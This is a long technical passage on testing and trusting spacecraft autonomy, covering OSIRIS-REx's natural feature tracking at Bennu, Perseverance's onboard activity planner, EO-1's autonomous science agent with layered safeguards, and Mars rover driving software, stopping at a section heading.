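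OSIRIS-REx had to touch down within 25 m of its target on the asteroid Bennu. Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, in *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, report that the lidar guidance met this requirement with over 20% to spare anywhere on the asteroid. Verification therefore succeeded, but validation failed because the requirement assumed a surface much smoother than the real one. Moreau, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities for Greater Autonomy for OSIRIS-APEX Spacecraft Operations at Apophis*, recall that the team was shocked to find boulders as large as multi-storey buildings when the spacecraft arrived in December 2018. The largest sites without hazards were no more than 8 m in radius.

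Lidar could not directly measure sideways position, so the project made NFT the main system. It worked as follows:

1. Over many months, the team photographed and scanned Bennu and built a catalogue of surface features, with their shapes and brightness.
2. The spacecraft left orbit about 1 km from Bennu's centre. The ground team's estimate of its position and speed gave the onboard software a starting point.
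3. For each picture, the software drew the catalogued features as they should look from its estimated position. It compared these drawings with the picture, and a Kalman filter used the differences to correct the estimate.
4. About four hours after leaving orbit, at 125 m above the site, the spacecraft used the new estimate to adjust its next two burns. The second, at 50 m, matched its sideways speed to the turning surface.
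5. It then fell at about 10 cm/s. At 5 m, the software predicted the point of contact and decided whether to continue or fire the thrusters and leave.

A match also had to reach a minimum correlation score, a measure of how closely the drawing resembled the picture. The last decision was more elaborate. The original software could only abort if the spacecraft was heading too far from the centre of the site. After seeing Bennu, the team wrote new flight software that compared the predicted contact point with a map of hazards. If $f(x,y)$ is the probability density of the contact point and $H$ is the hazardous area, the software calculated

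$$P_{\text{unsafe}} = \iint_H f(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

and aborted if the result exceeded a threshold.

Berry and colleagues expected the prediction to be accurate to 1.27 m at three standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.42 m. If the predicted point lay 1 m from the straight edge of a hazardous area, the chance of touching that area would be about 0.9%, rising to 12% at half a metre. In their study, they set the threshold so that the total probability of unsafe contact across a site would be 0.5%, half of the 1% that the mission allowed.

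A lower threshold makes contact safer but an abort more likely. Berry and colleagues therefore ranked the possible sites by

$$P_{\text{success}} = 1 - P_{\text{abort}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

Because the software could abort bad approaches, the team could consider a site smaller than the area in which the spacecraft might arrive. But in an abort at 5 m, the thrusters could disturb the site so much that the team would have to move to its backup.

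#### From synthetic pictures to rehearsals

Testing began years before anyone had seen Bennu up close. Mario, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Ground Testing of Digital Terrain Models*, used synthetic models of the asteroid to find out which features the software could match. Smooth terrain was difficult, so the boulders that made Bennu dangerous to touch may have made it easier to navigate. The software also needed differences in surface brightness, not just shape. Terrain models made from photographs mostly worked better than those made from laser measurements, but they did worse when the test pictures were more than twice as sharp as the pictures used to build the model, or when the model understated the relief and so put shadows in the wrong places.

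After the spacecraft reached Bennu, the team could replace cautious assumptions with measurements and repeat its Monte Carlo analysis. The table gives errors at three standard deviations, which would cover about 99.7% of cases for a single normally distributed quantity.

| Quantity | Before launch | With flight data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest component of the position error on leaving orbit | 52.6 m | 20.6 m |
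| Error in NFT's position estimate at 125 m, in each direction | 3.0 m | 2.1 m |
| Error in the contact point | 17–20 m | 5.7–8.1 m |

Part of this improvement came from a changed assumption rather than better knowledge. The calculations before launch allowed for a failed thruster, while the later ones assumed that every thruster worked. Berry and colleagues acknowledge that they would have had to redo the calculations if one had failed. For Nightingale, the site the mission chose, the error in the contact point was 8.1 m, the largest of the four finalists.

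The team also rehearsed parts of the descent at Bennu. Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues report in *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG* that the first rehearsal, in April 2020, tested the departure from orbit and NFT's update to the burn at 125 m. It went well, and the project debated whether to skip the second. Some argued that the second rehearsal would take the spacecraft most of the way down, so it might as well continue and rely on the automatic abort. Others wanted more data first and worried about spoiling the site. The project leaders chose to rehearse again in August and delayed the sampling attempt until October.

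Even the two rehearsals left out the final approach and contact. They also showed that it is hard to keep a testbed matched to the vehicle. After the first rehearsal, the team planned to restart the spacecraft's computer to return its memory to a state the team could reproduce on the flight hardware simulator. Pandemic restrictions delayed the restart until late June, and it required the spacecraft to leave orbit and return over a four-week period.

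On 20 October 2020, Natural Feature Tracking (NFT) guided OSIRIS-REx to within 1 m of its target. *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* (Norman, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reports that contact was 3.5 cm and 1.4 seconds from the prediction and that every feature scored well above the minimum. The software put the probability of unsafe contact at 0%, so it never had to abort. The flight is therefore strong evidence that the navigation worked under these conditions, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the abort, which the team had tested only on the ground, would have saved the spacecraft on a bad approach.

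NFT also ran without an independent sensor to catch its errors. *OSIRIS-REx* (2017), the mission's overview paper, describes lidar guidance and NFT as two independent systems, but the flight computer was not powerful enough to run both at once. Getzandanner and colleagues recommend that future missions combine the two kinds of measurement.

### Checking the simulator

A simulator can support a claim about a vehicle only if someone has compared the simulator with reality, which is difficult before the vehicle arrives. The Mars 2020 team had years of orbital pictures of Mars and could visit deserts on Earth, whereas engineers preparing for Bennu had observations from Earth and their own assumptions.

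One solution is to test on an artificial world whose properties are known exactly. Before the spacecraft reached Bennu, members of the OSIRIS-REx team made simulated images of an artificial Bennu, built a terrain model from them by their usual method, and compared it with the original. *High-resolution shape models of Phobos and Deimos from stereophotoclinometry* reports a typical error of 0.1 m, or 2.5 pixel widths, in the position of surface features. This is a good test of the mapping method, but it could not reveal that the real asteroid was covered in boulders. If the same people choose both the artificial world and the software's assumptions, both can be wrong in the same way.

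A separate team can catch some of these errors. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center set up a group to check the OSIRIS-REx navigation results with its own tools. It was meant to be completely independent, but early in operations at Bennu the two groups decided they would learn more by comparing models and investigating differences together. Getzandanner and colleagues considered this more useful than checking every result separately, and it probably does help find mistakes quickly. But people who adjust their models to agree with each other may come to share an error, which makes their later agreement weaker evidence.

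The best check is to record a prediction before seeing the answer. At Bennu, navigators repeatedly predicted the spacecraft's path and later compared it with a reconstruction from tracking data and pictures. This let them find and correct errors in their estimates of forces as small as the pressure of sunlight. Some of the errors were in the mission's favour. Analysis before launch had predicted that heat would bend the deck under the cameras and spoil their aim, but the alignment proved far more stable, which made navigation easier and probably more accurate.

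The same spacecraft, now called OSIRIS-APEX, should reach the asteroid Apophis in 2029. Moreau and colleagues are studying whether to use onboard navigation for aiming most of its scientific observations, not only for a four-hour descent. This would reduce the work of a team with about two-thirds of the budget it had at Bennu. But nobody knows exactly how Apophis wobbles as it rotates, and its close pass by Earth in April 2029 will probably change the motion. Until the spacecraft arrives, the team can only simulate a range of possible rotations and test whether the software works for all of them.

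## Case report: the activity planner on Perseverance

Perseverance had already operated on Mars for over a year when engineers tested its onboard planner, so they could use real plans and temperatures from Mars. The OSIRIS-REx team lacked this advantage before reaching Bennu. JPL began developing the planner in 2016, and it took over the rover's daily schedule on 5 October 2023. Deep Space 1, EO-1 and ASTERIA had flown planners before, but Reich and Chien (2025) point out in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that Perseverance is a much more complex and valuable vehicle.

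JPL calls the software on the rover the On Board Planner. It is part of Simple Planner, which also includes the tools and procedures that people use on Earth.

### Fixed schedules and idle time

Until October 2023, Perseverance followed a timed command list, the master sequence, as earlier Mars rovers had. The list also fixed when the rover would sleep and heat its motors, so operators planned cautiously. In 2016, Gaines and other JPL researchers studied the effect of this caution on Curiosity. They found that activities took 28% less time than planned on average, according to Parjan and Gaines. At that rate, an activity given an hour would end after about 43 minutes, and the rover would wait for the other 17. Waiting drains stored energy because the rover uses more power while awake than its nuclear source supplies.

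Much of the waste comes from giving every activity its own margin. Suppose ten activities take 30 minutes each on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. A margin of two standard deviations for each activity adds up to 100 minutes. If the durations are independent, the standard deviation of their total is only

$$5\sqrt{10} \approx 16 \text{ minutes},$$

so a shared margin of two standard deviations is about 32 minutes. The saving is smaller if the durations rise together, as they might on a cold morning when every motor takes longer to warm up. To share a margin at all, the rover has to start each activity when the previous one ends instead of at a fixed time.

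### How the planner builds and changes a schedule

The planner works as follows:

1. Operators send a file of up to 100 activities. They give each one a priority, an expected duration, a window in which it may run, and any conditions that depend on other activities. They also set limits on the battery's charge, including how much must remain when the next plan takes over.
2. The planner takes a limited number of these activities and places them in order of priority. It looks for a time that satisfies all the constraints, adds any heating the activity needs, and moves on to the next one. It never moves an activity it has already placed to make room for another.
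3. Once a second, a separate program called the plan controller checks whether it can adjust the schedule. It can start an activity early if the previous one has finished, or hold it back if a motor is still too cold. If the delay becomes too long, the controller rejects the activity and the planner tries to find it another time.
4. If an activity runs past its cutoff time, the controller stops it and runs a cleanup sequence.
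5. The planner builds a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes, and when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. It also does this every hour while the rover is awake.

The rover keeps working while the planner builds a schedule, so the planner cannot schedule new activities to start during a short period called the commit window. The controller decides whether activities already committed for that period are ready to begin.

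The planner also decides when the rover sleeps. For each activity, it uses a running prediction of the battery's charge to find times when the activity would not take the charge below the minimum allowed. To keep the heating calculation manageable, it divides the day into ten-minute intervals and assumes a constant temperature within each.

Because the planner never backtracks, it can miss a schedule that a person would easily find. Suppose an important one-hour measurement can run at any time between 10:00 and 14:00, and the planner places it at 10:00. A less important observation can run only between 10:00 and 11:00, so the planner leaves it out. Moving the measurement to 11:00 would have made room for both.

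Operators can avoid this by giving the observation a higher priority, but they have to anticipate the problem. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes ground tools that use the same core algorithm as the rover to help operators predict what the planner may do with a plan and later reconstruct what it did. Sharing the algorithm makes the predictions more faithful, but an error in it would affect both the prediction and the rover.

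### What happens when an activity fails

Parjan and Gaines describe a test with a chain of five activities, linked as the rover's driving team would link its own. The version below uses the same conditions but invented activities and times.

| Activity | Condition for starting | First schedule | After the steering check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering check | None | 10:00–10:20 | Fails at 10:20 |
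| Picture of the ground ahead | None | 10:20–10:40 | 10:20–10:40 |
| Drive | The check succeeded and the picture activity has finished | 10:40–12:10 | Not scheduled |
| Panorama | The drive has finished or is not scheduled | 12:10–12:40 | 10:40–11:10 |
| Weather measurement | The panorama has finished or is not scheduled, and it is at least 12:30 | 12:40–13:00 | 12:30–12:50 |

After the failed check, the planner generates a new schedule. It removes the drive, whose condition can no longer be met, and moves the panorama into the freed time. The rover can sleep from 11:10 until it has to wake for the weather measurement. Under a master sequence, the panorama would have stayed at 12:10.

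The result depends on how operators write the conditions. If the panorama requires a finished drive, it cannot run once the drive has dropped out. If the weather measurement also requires a finished panorama, one failed check removes all three activities from the plan. The looser condition avoids this, but it also lets the rover take a panorama of a place it has not left, which may be useless. Operators used to worry about exact times and now have to work out carefully which activities depend on each other.

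One of the planner's requirements deals with mistyped activity numbers. If a condition refers to an activity that is in neither the current plan nor the previous two, the planner must treat that part of the condition as false. This applies even to the condition that the missing activity is "not scheduled", although that is literally true. A mistyped number is therefore more likely to hold an activity back than to let it run at the wrong time.

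### A design that engineers could test

Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 MHz, and Reich and Chien estimate that a modern phone has 50 times its computing power. The planner shares this processor with software that keeps the rover safe. A planner that occasionally took ten minutes to find a better schedule could do more harm than one that always produced a mediocre schedule in under a minute.

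JPL researchers therefore worked out in 2017 how the planner's workload grows with the size of a plan. For $n$ activities and $p$ preheats, the largest term in their formula simplifies to

$$\left(8 + 128(1+p)^3\right)n^3.$$

If the number of preheats stays the same, doubling the number of activities multiplies this term by eight, so it is important to limit how many activities the planner considers at once. The team originally planned to add this limit in the second release. But tests of the whole system showed that plans covering several sols needed more activities than expected, so the team added and tested the limit in the first release.

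The analysis also led the team to replace the root finding that an early design used in its heating calculations. Root finding solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess, which can take an unpredictable number of steps. The team used a table lookup instead, which always takes the same time. They then argued that the planner must always stop because the input to each part of the algorithm has a bounded size. This argument covers the algorithm but not the code, and Reich and Chien class it as an informal method.

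The planner's processor priority was harder to choose. A low priority would make the planner finish slowly, so the commit window would have to be long and the rover would lose much of the time the planner was meant to save, but a high priority could starve other essential software of processor time. The designers gave it a fairly high priority and reduced how often it runs. The plan controller makes small adjustments without a new schedule, and a throttle prevents the planner from restarting too soon, even if many activities fail in quick succession. The designers estimated that a run would usually take under 30 seconds, with an upper estimate of 60 seconds.

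The team also developed a variable-length commit window. The planner takes less time late in a plan, when fewer activities remain, so a model could predict each run's duration and shorten the window to match. This method worked well enough to consider for flight, but the team decided that the gain did not justify the extra complexity and testing. That seems plausible, because if the planner ran 16 times a sol, with a fixed window of 60 seconds and an average run of 20 seconds, perfect prediction would save at most about 11 minutes a sol. The controller can already recover much of that time by starting an activity early once the planner has finished.

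The effort of testing kept several other features out of use. *Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists capabilities in the flight software that the mission has not switched on and does not intend to, including activities that expand to fill spare time and preferred times for activities. In each case, the team judged that the benefit to operators would not justify the work of verification, new procedures and rehearsals. Parjan and Gaines had expected the second release to include expanding activities, so the team was still dropping features after the planner entered service.

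### The test campaign

Engineers began testing in October 2021 and did most of it for the first release in spring 2022. Parjan and Gaines report that they covered 154 requirements with 32 "verification activities", each a group of related test cases, and found 57 anomalies. Reich and Chien later gave totals of 35 verification activities, 182 test cases and 59 problem reports, but only 139 requirements and items of software guidance, so they probably counted requirements differently.

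For each verification activity, engineers agreed with the programmers on which tests would cover the requirements. They tried the tests in a quick simulation, then ran them officially in a more realistic one and searched the results for anything they could not explain. The tests counted as evidence only after the leaders of the testing team approved a report.

The engineers used four test venues:

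| Venue | What is real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner | Developing test cases quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most official tests, at six to eight times real speed |
| Mission System Testbed | The flight software and the type of computer on the rover | Tests of speed, and of heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Real driving and imaging, and full rehearsals |

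Most tests targeted a single capability. In one, a plan contained 20 activities and the planner could consider only ten. The engineers gave one important activity a window that ended before the plan began. The eleventh activity in order of priority then appeared in the first schedule, which showed that the expired activity was not taking up one of the ten places. Engineers learn little from a test like this about how the planner handles an ordinary sol, but if the test fails, they know where to look.

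Engineers on EO-1 had relied more on complete scenarios, starting with an expected plan and varying its values. Reich and Chien consider that approach insufficient for Perseverance, because Mars is more variable than Earth orbit and a rover's activities are less predictable than a satellite's. The team still used scenarios as a second source of evidence, converting plans that the rover had carried out between sols 100 and 600 and running them with the planner in control. Engineers used the plans from a long-distance driving campaign on sols 385 to 410 to compare how far the rover would have driven under each system.

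The team dropped formal Monte Carlo testing because it had these real plans and measurements. Reich and Chien add that such testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing. The team's reason is fairly good, because engineers who invent random sols have to guess how drive times, temperatures and battery charge vary together, whereas a recorded sol contains a realistic combination. But 500 sols is only about three-quarters of a Martian year, so part of the seasonal cycle was missing. The recorded plans also came from operators who had left large margins, while the planner was meant to let them work closer to the limits. Randomly varying the durations and temperatures in the real plans could have covered more of those tighter cases.

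When engineers found an anomaly, they either corrected the software or adopted a workaround, such as a new flight rule. A workaround avoids the risk of changing the code, but it works only if operators follow it. After a correction, the engineers repeated the test that had exposed the problem. They also reran a large part of the test campaign on the next version of the flight software. Most of that work was manual, and they wanted to automate a smaller, representative set of tests in future.

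### Why heating caused so many problems

Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, which affects almost every other decision the planner makes. Motors and some instruments must be warm before the rover can use them. Heating them takes a different amount of time depending on the time of day, and it uses energy that other activities may need.

Two activities that use the same motor can also share a preheat. Suppose the rover will use its arm at 10:00 and again at 11:00, and starts warming the motors at 8:30. If the first activity is cancelled at 9:00, the planner could keep the motors warm for the second or let them cool and reheat them later. Reheating later may take less time because the air is warmer, but the rover may be scheduled to sleep then. Cancelling one activity can therefore change the heating, the energy forecast and the sleep schedule.

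Sleep complicates heating because the main computer is off. If heating has to continue, the computer hands control of the heaters to another electronics unit and takes it back on waking. The rover also cannot heat certain devices at some times of day. If a preheat ends early, the temperature sensor may not show how much heat has reached the rest of the mechanism.

To test these cases, engineers replaced sensor readings with chosen temperatures, including full daily cycles and the gradual rise during a preheat. They also altered the planner's heating tables to force it into unusual schedules. These methods can test whether the planner responds correctly to a given temperature, but engineers still need to know how the real hardware warms up.

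Some hardware did not suit flexible scheduling. Switching the sample handling arm's heaters puts an extra mechanical load on the arm, which can upset its force measurements and trigger fault protection, so the team has to force the rover to stay awake across several activities when using the arm. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic chemicals and minerals, has a narrow range of acceptable temperatures and does not tolerate changes to its heating well. The planner's basic method was sound in both cases, but the team needed exceptions that someone looking only at the scheduling software might not have anticipated.

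### Training and a gradual release

Waldram explains that keeping the old system for the cases the planner handled badly would have required two sets of tools and training, taken operators longer, and increased the risk of sending a wrong command. Before switching, the team listed everything operators could do under the old system and looked for a workable way to do each with the new one.

In July 2022, a small operations team held a rehearsal in which it planned observations and ran them on the Earth-based rover. A second rehearsal in November included the first autonomous drive under the planner's control. The planner then controlled the rover on Mars in three trials between May and July 2023. The first lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved no mechanisms. The second added communication, sleep and heating, again with dummy activities. In the third, the planner ran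 real science and engineering activities for a whole sol. All three succeeded, which gave the team evidence that its simulation results applied to the rover on Mars.

The operators needed preparation too. Simple Planner's developers met the instrument teams every week from February to May 2023 and held practice planning sessions from April to September. One practice session covered switching to the old system and back. Over 150 people took part in a seven-session course with more than ten hours of material. The developers assured scientists that they would still control what their activities contained and when each could run, and that the new system would not make the science worse.

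From 2 to 14 August 2023, the mission held a full rehearsal with its usual procedures and tools. Operators wrote a plan, ran it on the Earth-based rover, and used the results to plan the next sol. The rehearsal met all its objectives except keeping heating under control during the handover from one plan to the next, which it met only partly.

On 25 August, about six weeks before the planner took control on Mars, operators began writing plans with flexible constraints. For about the first six months, a specialist called the planner chair attended planning sessions and helped interpret what the rover had done. The chair could notice misunderstandings that engineers following a written procedure would miss. Other engineers took over the work as they gained experience.

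The first release could start activities earlier or later but had to keep them in order. The second release could also reorder activities within limits and add optional ones if the rover had enough time and energy. Splitting the releases let operators learn the simpler system while engineers tested the more flexible one.

### The operating record

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols. It had built 10,688 schedules and executed 11,864 activities that people had requested. A conference talk with the same title (Chien, 2026) puts the total by December 2025 at over 400 plans and 700 sols, with an average of about 16 schedule revisions a day.

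Waldram counted 25 reports of anomalies connected with Simple Planner up to early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. The count is broad, since it includes new ground tools and procedures, and people caught most of the problems on the ground. Six of the reports concerned activities that failed. Where a problem had two causes, Waldram seems to have split it between them:

| Main cause | Activity failures |
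|---|---|
| Heating | 3.5 |
| The planner's flight software | 1.5 |
| Ground tools or procedures | 1 |

Heating remained the largest problem in flight, partly because the new ground scripts for preparing heating data were imperfect and operators had to check the results by hand. One of the software problems appeared when the mission activated a plan by an unusual radio route and the rover rejected the file.

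None of these anomalies forced the mission back to master sequences, although it did return to them for about three weeks in late 2023, when the Sun was between Earth and Mars, and again for a software update. This record is good evidence that the planner is usable in daily operations, but weaker evidence about rare dangers. If none of the 656 sols contained a planning error serious enough to threaten the rover, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such errors is still about 0.46% per sol, or roughly three in a Martian year. To support a stronger claim, the mission needs its tests and fault protection.

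### How much more science?

The first benefits appeared within weeks. One drive ran 70 m farther than predicted and freed a sol for other work. Better control of heating also improved some measurements. Chien gives the example of SHERLOC, which operators used to heat for longer than necessary as a precaution. The planner can begin heating later on a warm day, or start the observation as soon as the instrument is ready if scientists have allowed its time to change.

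In the first weeks, the rover had to discard about 20% of the energy it saved because its battery was full. The ground tools also continued to underestimate the battery's charge, so operators planned less than the rover could have done. Optional activities partly solve this problem because the rover can run them after measuring its actual charge.

Chien found, in what he calls an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, that 96% of optional activities ran successfully and added about 7.7% to the activities that operators had directly requested. He thinks the planner contributes more by reducing the number of sols the rover spends recharging, which the 7.7% does not include. But the figure could overstate the gain, because many of the optional activities are routine weather observations, some of which operators might previously have put in the fixed schedule.

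The most recent estimate, in Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), is higher. It cites a paper's finding that the planner has raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10%. In the same week, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) wrote in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the rover's idle time had fallen "significantly". A gain of 10% is plausible given the 7.7% from optional activities and the time saved on recharging. It is also well below the 28% by which Curiosity's activities under-ran, as expected when some of the saved time and energy goes unused.

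Any gain is hard to credit to the planner alone, because the mission changed in other ways after 2023. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) describes several driving upgrades. Engineers raised the limit on the rover's tilt, allowed it to pass over taller rocks and gave it a way to find its position from orbital images. These could all lengthen drives. The rover also moved onto steeper ground, its nuclear power source weakened, and its operators became more experienced. A simple comparison of the years before and after October 2023 would mix the planner's effect with all of these.

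Comparisons within a single plan are more convincing. If an activity was due to end at noon and ended at 11:30, engineers can see whether the planner used the half hour. They can also simulate the same sol under both systems, as they did with the driving campaign, although the result then depends on the simulator. Alternating the two systems on Mars would have been a better test, but the mission had good reasons not to make operators switch back and forth.

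Most of the evidence also comes from people who built the planner. Gaines led the study that identified the problem on Curiosity, helped write the flight software and worked on the team that tested it. He also co-wrote the main account of the tests and the 2026 article. His knowledge of the system probably made the tests better, but an independent measurement of the gain in science would be useful. Self-reporting matters less for the number of sols and plans, which others on the mission could easily check, than for "productivity", which depends on what the researchers choose to count.

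The planner's late start made it easier to assure, but another mission might not have the same advantages. The original goals included using the planner within 90 days of landing and planning each sol in five hours. It started more than two years late, and planning averaged 6.5 hours in the period to January 2025. But the delay gave engineers hundreds of real plans, an experienced operations team and a working system to fall back on. A lander that had to rely on its planner from the first day would have none of these, and its engineers would need the Monte Carlo tests that Perseverance's team was able to drop.

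## Flight trials and operating records

Perseverance already worked without its new planner, so engineers could try the planner on Mars for half an hour and then go back to the old system. Most new autonomy is harder to introduce because of the trust gap that Hobbs and colleagues describe, in which a system without a flight record rarely gets a vehicle on which to build one.

Flying the software on the valuable vehicle until a record builds up is impractical. Suppose a manager will accept a new driving program only if the chance of losing the rover is below 1 in 1,000 per drive. The formula for clean runs implies that engineers would need about 3,000 drives without a loss to show this from flight alone. At one drive per sol, that would take over eight years, and the rover would face the unknown risk throughout. Projects have instead looked for ways to fly autonomy where a mistake would do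 less damage.

### Ways to start a flight record

One option is to run the trial on a cheap vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues flew a neural-network controller on a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units, which had to keep a sensor on target and away from the Sun. They note that pointing is safer to test than moving, because a pointing error may interrupt power or contact for a while, whereas a movement error may cause a collision. Before the flight, they ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with other flight hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in how the software calculated its commands. After the flight, the team reran the ground tests from the satellite's actual starting conditions and got similar behaviour. This evidence about the ground tests may be the most transferable result of a cheap flight, since a more expensive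 mission could use the same kind of simulator even if its vehicle is very different.

A team can also try the software in an extended mission, as ASTERIA's did with its planner. By then the vehicle may be worn and the team smaller, so it can be hard to tell whether the software caused a failure.

Engineers can also make a dangerous manoeuvre safer without changing the software. Hobbs and colleagues, in their earlier paper on readiness levels, describe tests in which two satellites practise close operations while 50 km apart. Each satellite's software receives data that puts the other 1 km away. A steering mistake wastes fuel but cannot cause a collision. However, the test checks the steering much better than the vision, because the real sensors have no nearby satellite to detect.

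In shadow mode, the software receives live flight data and decides what it would do, but nothing carries out its decisions. Operators can compare them with their own. The software could still interfere with other programs or corrupt data, which Hobbs and colleagues think good engineering can generally prevent. A more serious limitation is that shadow mode does not close the loop. Suppose the software agrees with the operators on 99% of steering decisions, and a drive requires 100 of them. If the decisions are independent, the chance that it agrees throughout is

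$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

On the other 63% of drives, the software would have left the operators' route at some point, and nobody would learn what it would have done next. Shadow mode is therefore better suited to decisions that barely affect later ones, such as which rock to photograph.

Operators can then grant authority in steps. *Autonomy & Automation in Deep Space Mission Operations*, a presentation by a JPL manager (Chung, 2023), lists a gradual increase in automated operations and bounds on what the software may do among the conditions for trust. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a European Space Agency rover trial in Chile's Atacama Desert, where operators moved from simple commands to high-level tasks over several days as the software performed as expected. This is a sensible way to learn a system, but a few good days can also make people overconfident. A project can reduce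 that risk by deciding in advance what the software must do before operators give it more authority, and what would lead them to reduce that authority.

### Earth Observing-1

NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite combined several of these approaches. It had cost over $100 million, and its operators had more than three years of experience with it when JPL's Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment began to take control. The software followed up events such as volcanic eruptions and floods. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005) report in *Safe Agents in Space* that it also sent only the most valuable data to Earth.

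EO-1 was close to Earth but often out of contact. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) says that a typical low-orbit satellite has eight ten-minute contacts a day, which leaves it unsupervised for more than 22 hours.

The software added two layers above the satellite's existing flight software. CASPER, the planner, scheduled activities over tens of minutes or longer. An executive called SCL turned each activity into commands and responded to events within seconds. The flight software treated these commands as if they had come from the ground, and its fault protection could reject them. The commands all passed through a single software bridge, so operators could easily disable the autonomy software.

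#### Safeguards in layers

Specialists in each of the satellite's subsystems listed the ways in which the autonomy might cause harm. The team then added safeguards against each hazard at several levels. Cichy and colleagues give two examples:

| Level | An instrument stays on too long and overheats | An instrument is exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command soon enough | Check where the satellite points while the covers are open |
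| Planner | Schedules both commands together, within the time limit | Plans turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Times the instrument and switches it off | Refuses to start a turn while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into safe mode |

The four levels were not fully independent. If they had been, and each had missed one unsafe command in ten, all four would have missed only one in 10,000. The team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model, which kept the two consistent but could also copy a mistake in the model into the checks. In their published example, Cichy and colleagues write that an instrument's cover must be open during a calibration, but both the planner's constraint and the check generated from it require the cover to be closed. This may be only an error in the paper,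 but if the flight model had contained the same mistake, the executive would have enforced it too.

The team also looked for such mistakes by giving the planner old observation requests and comparing its commands with those that operators had sent. A difference in the order of the commands could reveal a constraint missing from the model. The team replayed the satellite's recorded responses as well, to check whether the model had predicted them correctly.

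#### Three sets of tests

The testers had little time, so they concentrated on safety, because they could tolerate a missed image but not damage to the satellite. Testing every combination of parameter values would have taken $2^{36}$ tests, or about 69 billion, even with only a normal and a failure value for each parameter. Each test took a few hours, and at three hours each, one computer would have needed over 23 million years to run them all.

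Instead, the team started from the way EO-1 normally worked, which was to turn, take up to five images, send them down and clear the recorder. Each test covered seven days of operations and belonged to one of three sets:

- **Baseline tests** used the expected sequence and values, so that engineers could easily trace any anomaly.
- **Stochastic tests** drew values at random around the expected ones. For example, an image normally lasted about 8 seconds, and the wider acceptable range extended 5 seconds either way. With a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, about 95% of images would last between 3 and 13 seconds. The team shifted the distributions in some tests to produce more extreme values.
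- **Environmental tests** also varied the satellite's initial state and its responses to commands, and could introduce an unexpected event at any moment.

A separate safety monitor checked the commands for violations. Its programmers did not know how the planner's or executive's models worked, so they were less likely to repeat the same mistakes in logic. But they used the same list of constraints, so the monitor could not catch a hazard missing from it.

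Before a version could fly, it had to complete a simulated year on ordinary computers, a month on boards closer to the flight computer and a week on the flight testbeds, all without an identified failure. The simulated year amounted to only 52 week-long tests, so by the formula for clean runs, the failure rate could still have been as high as 5.6% per week, or nearly three failures a year. The single week on the flight testbeds gave almost no statistical assurance, though it could reveal timing problems that the faster computers would miss. The team had run over six years of simulated operations within six months, but it cannot simply add those years together if the software changed during that time. Most of the confidence therefore had to come from the safeguards and a cautious start in orbit.

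#### Taking control

The handover took a little over a year:

| Date | What happened on the satellite |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | The software looked for clouds in images |
| May 2003 | Engineers checked that its commands could reach the flight software |
| July 2003 | The satellite ran command sequences that the planner had produced on the ground |
| August 2003 | Engineers uploaded the full software |
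| October 2003 | The software commanded a calibration image and sent it down |
| January 2004 | It made its first science observation |
| April 2004 | It analysed an observation and chose a follow-up by itself |
| May 2004 | The team began to expand its use |

Each stage added one main source of risk. In July 2003, for example, the planner was not yet on board, and people could inspect its output on Earth before the satellite acted on it. If the commands had caused a problem, engineers would have known that onboard planning was not the cause.

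Chien reports that the software stayed in use until 2017, about 13 years after its first observation. This is some of the best evidence that operators will keep using an onboard planner once they have one. But the satellite repeated similar orbits and activities, and its older fault protection stayed in place throughout. The record is therefore stronger evidence for using the planner under these conditions than for the planner alone.

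### How a rover finds its way

Autonomous driving has a longer record on Mars. Chung lists AutoNav, JPL's family of driving software, on Spirit and Opportunity, Curiosity, and Perseverance. The general method is:

1. Two cameras photograph the ground from slightly different positions. The software matches points in the two pictures and calculates their distances.
2. It builds a map and marks ground that is too steep or too rough. On Perseverance, it also adds "keepout zones" that people have marked as forbidden.
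3. It chooses a path through the map. Perseverance's version looks up to 15 m ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*.
4. As the rover drives, visual odometry compares successive pictures to measure how far it has really moved. If the wheels have turned enough for 10 m but the rover has moved 6 m, the slip is 40%.
5. Separate checks stop the drive if a limit is exceeded. On Curiosity, Hobbs and colleagues report, these checks run eight times a second and cover quantities such as the rover's tilt.

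The short view ahead follows partly from the geometry of the cameras. If they are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, a point that appears $d$ pixels apart in the two pictures is at a distance

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

Suppose a hypothetical rover has stereo cameras mounted 0.4 m apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An error of half a pixel in disparity, the shift in a point's position between the two images, changes the measured distance by about 3 cm at 5 m, but by 28 cm at 15 m. Large rocks are still easy to see at 15 m, but small ones may be hard to distinguish from the error, so the rover has to keep making new maps as it approaches.

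### The driving record on Mars

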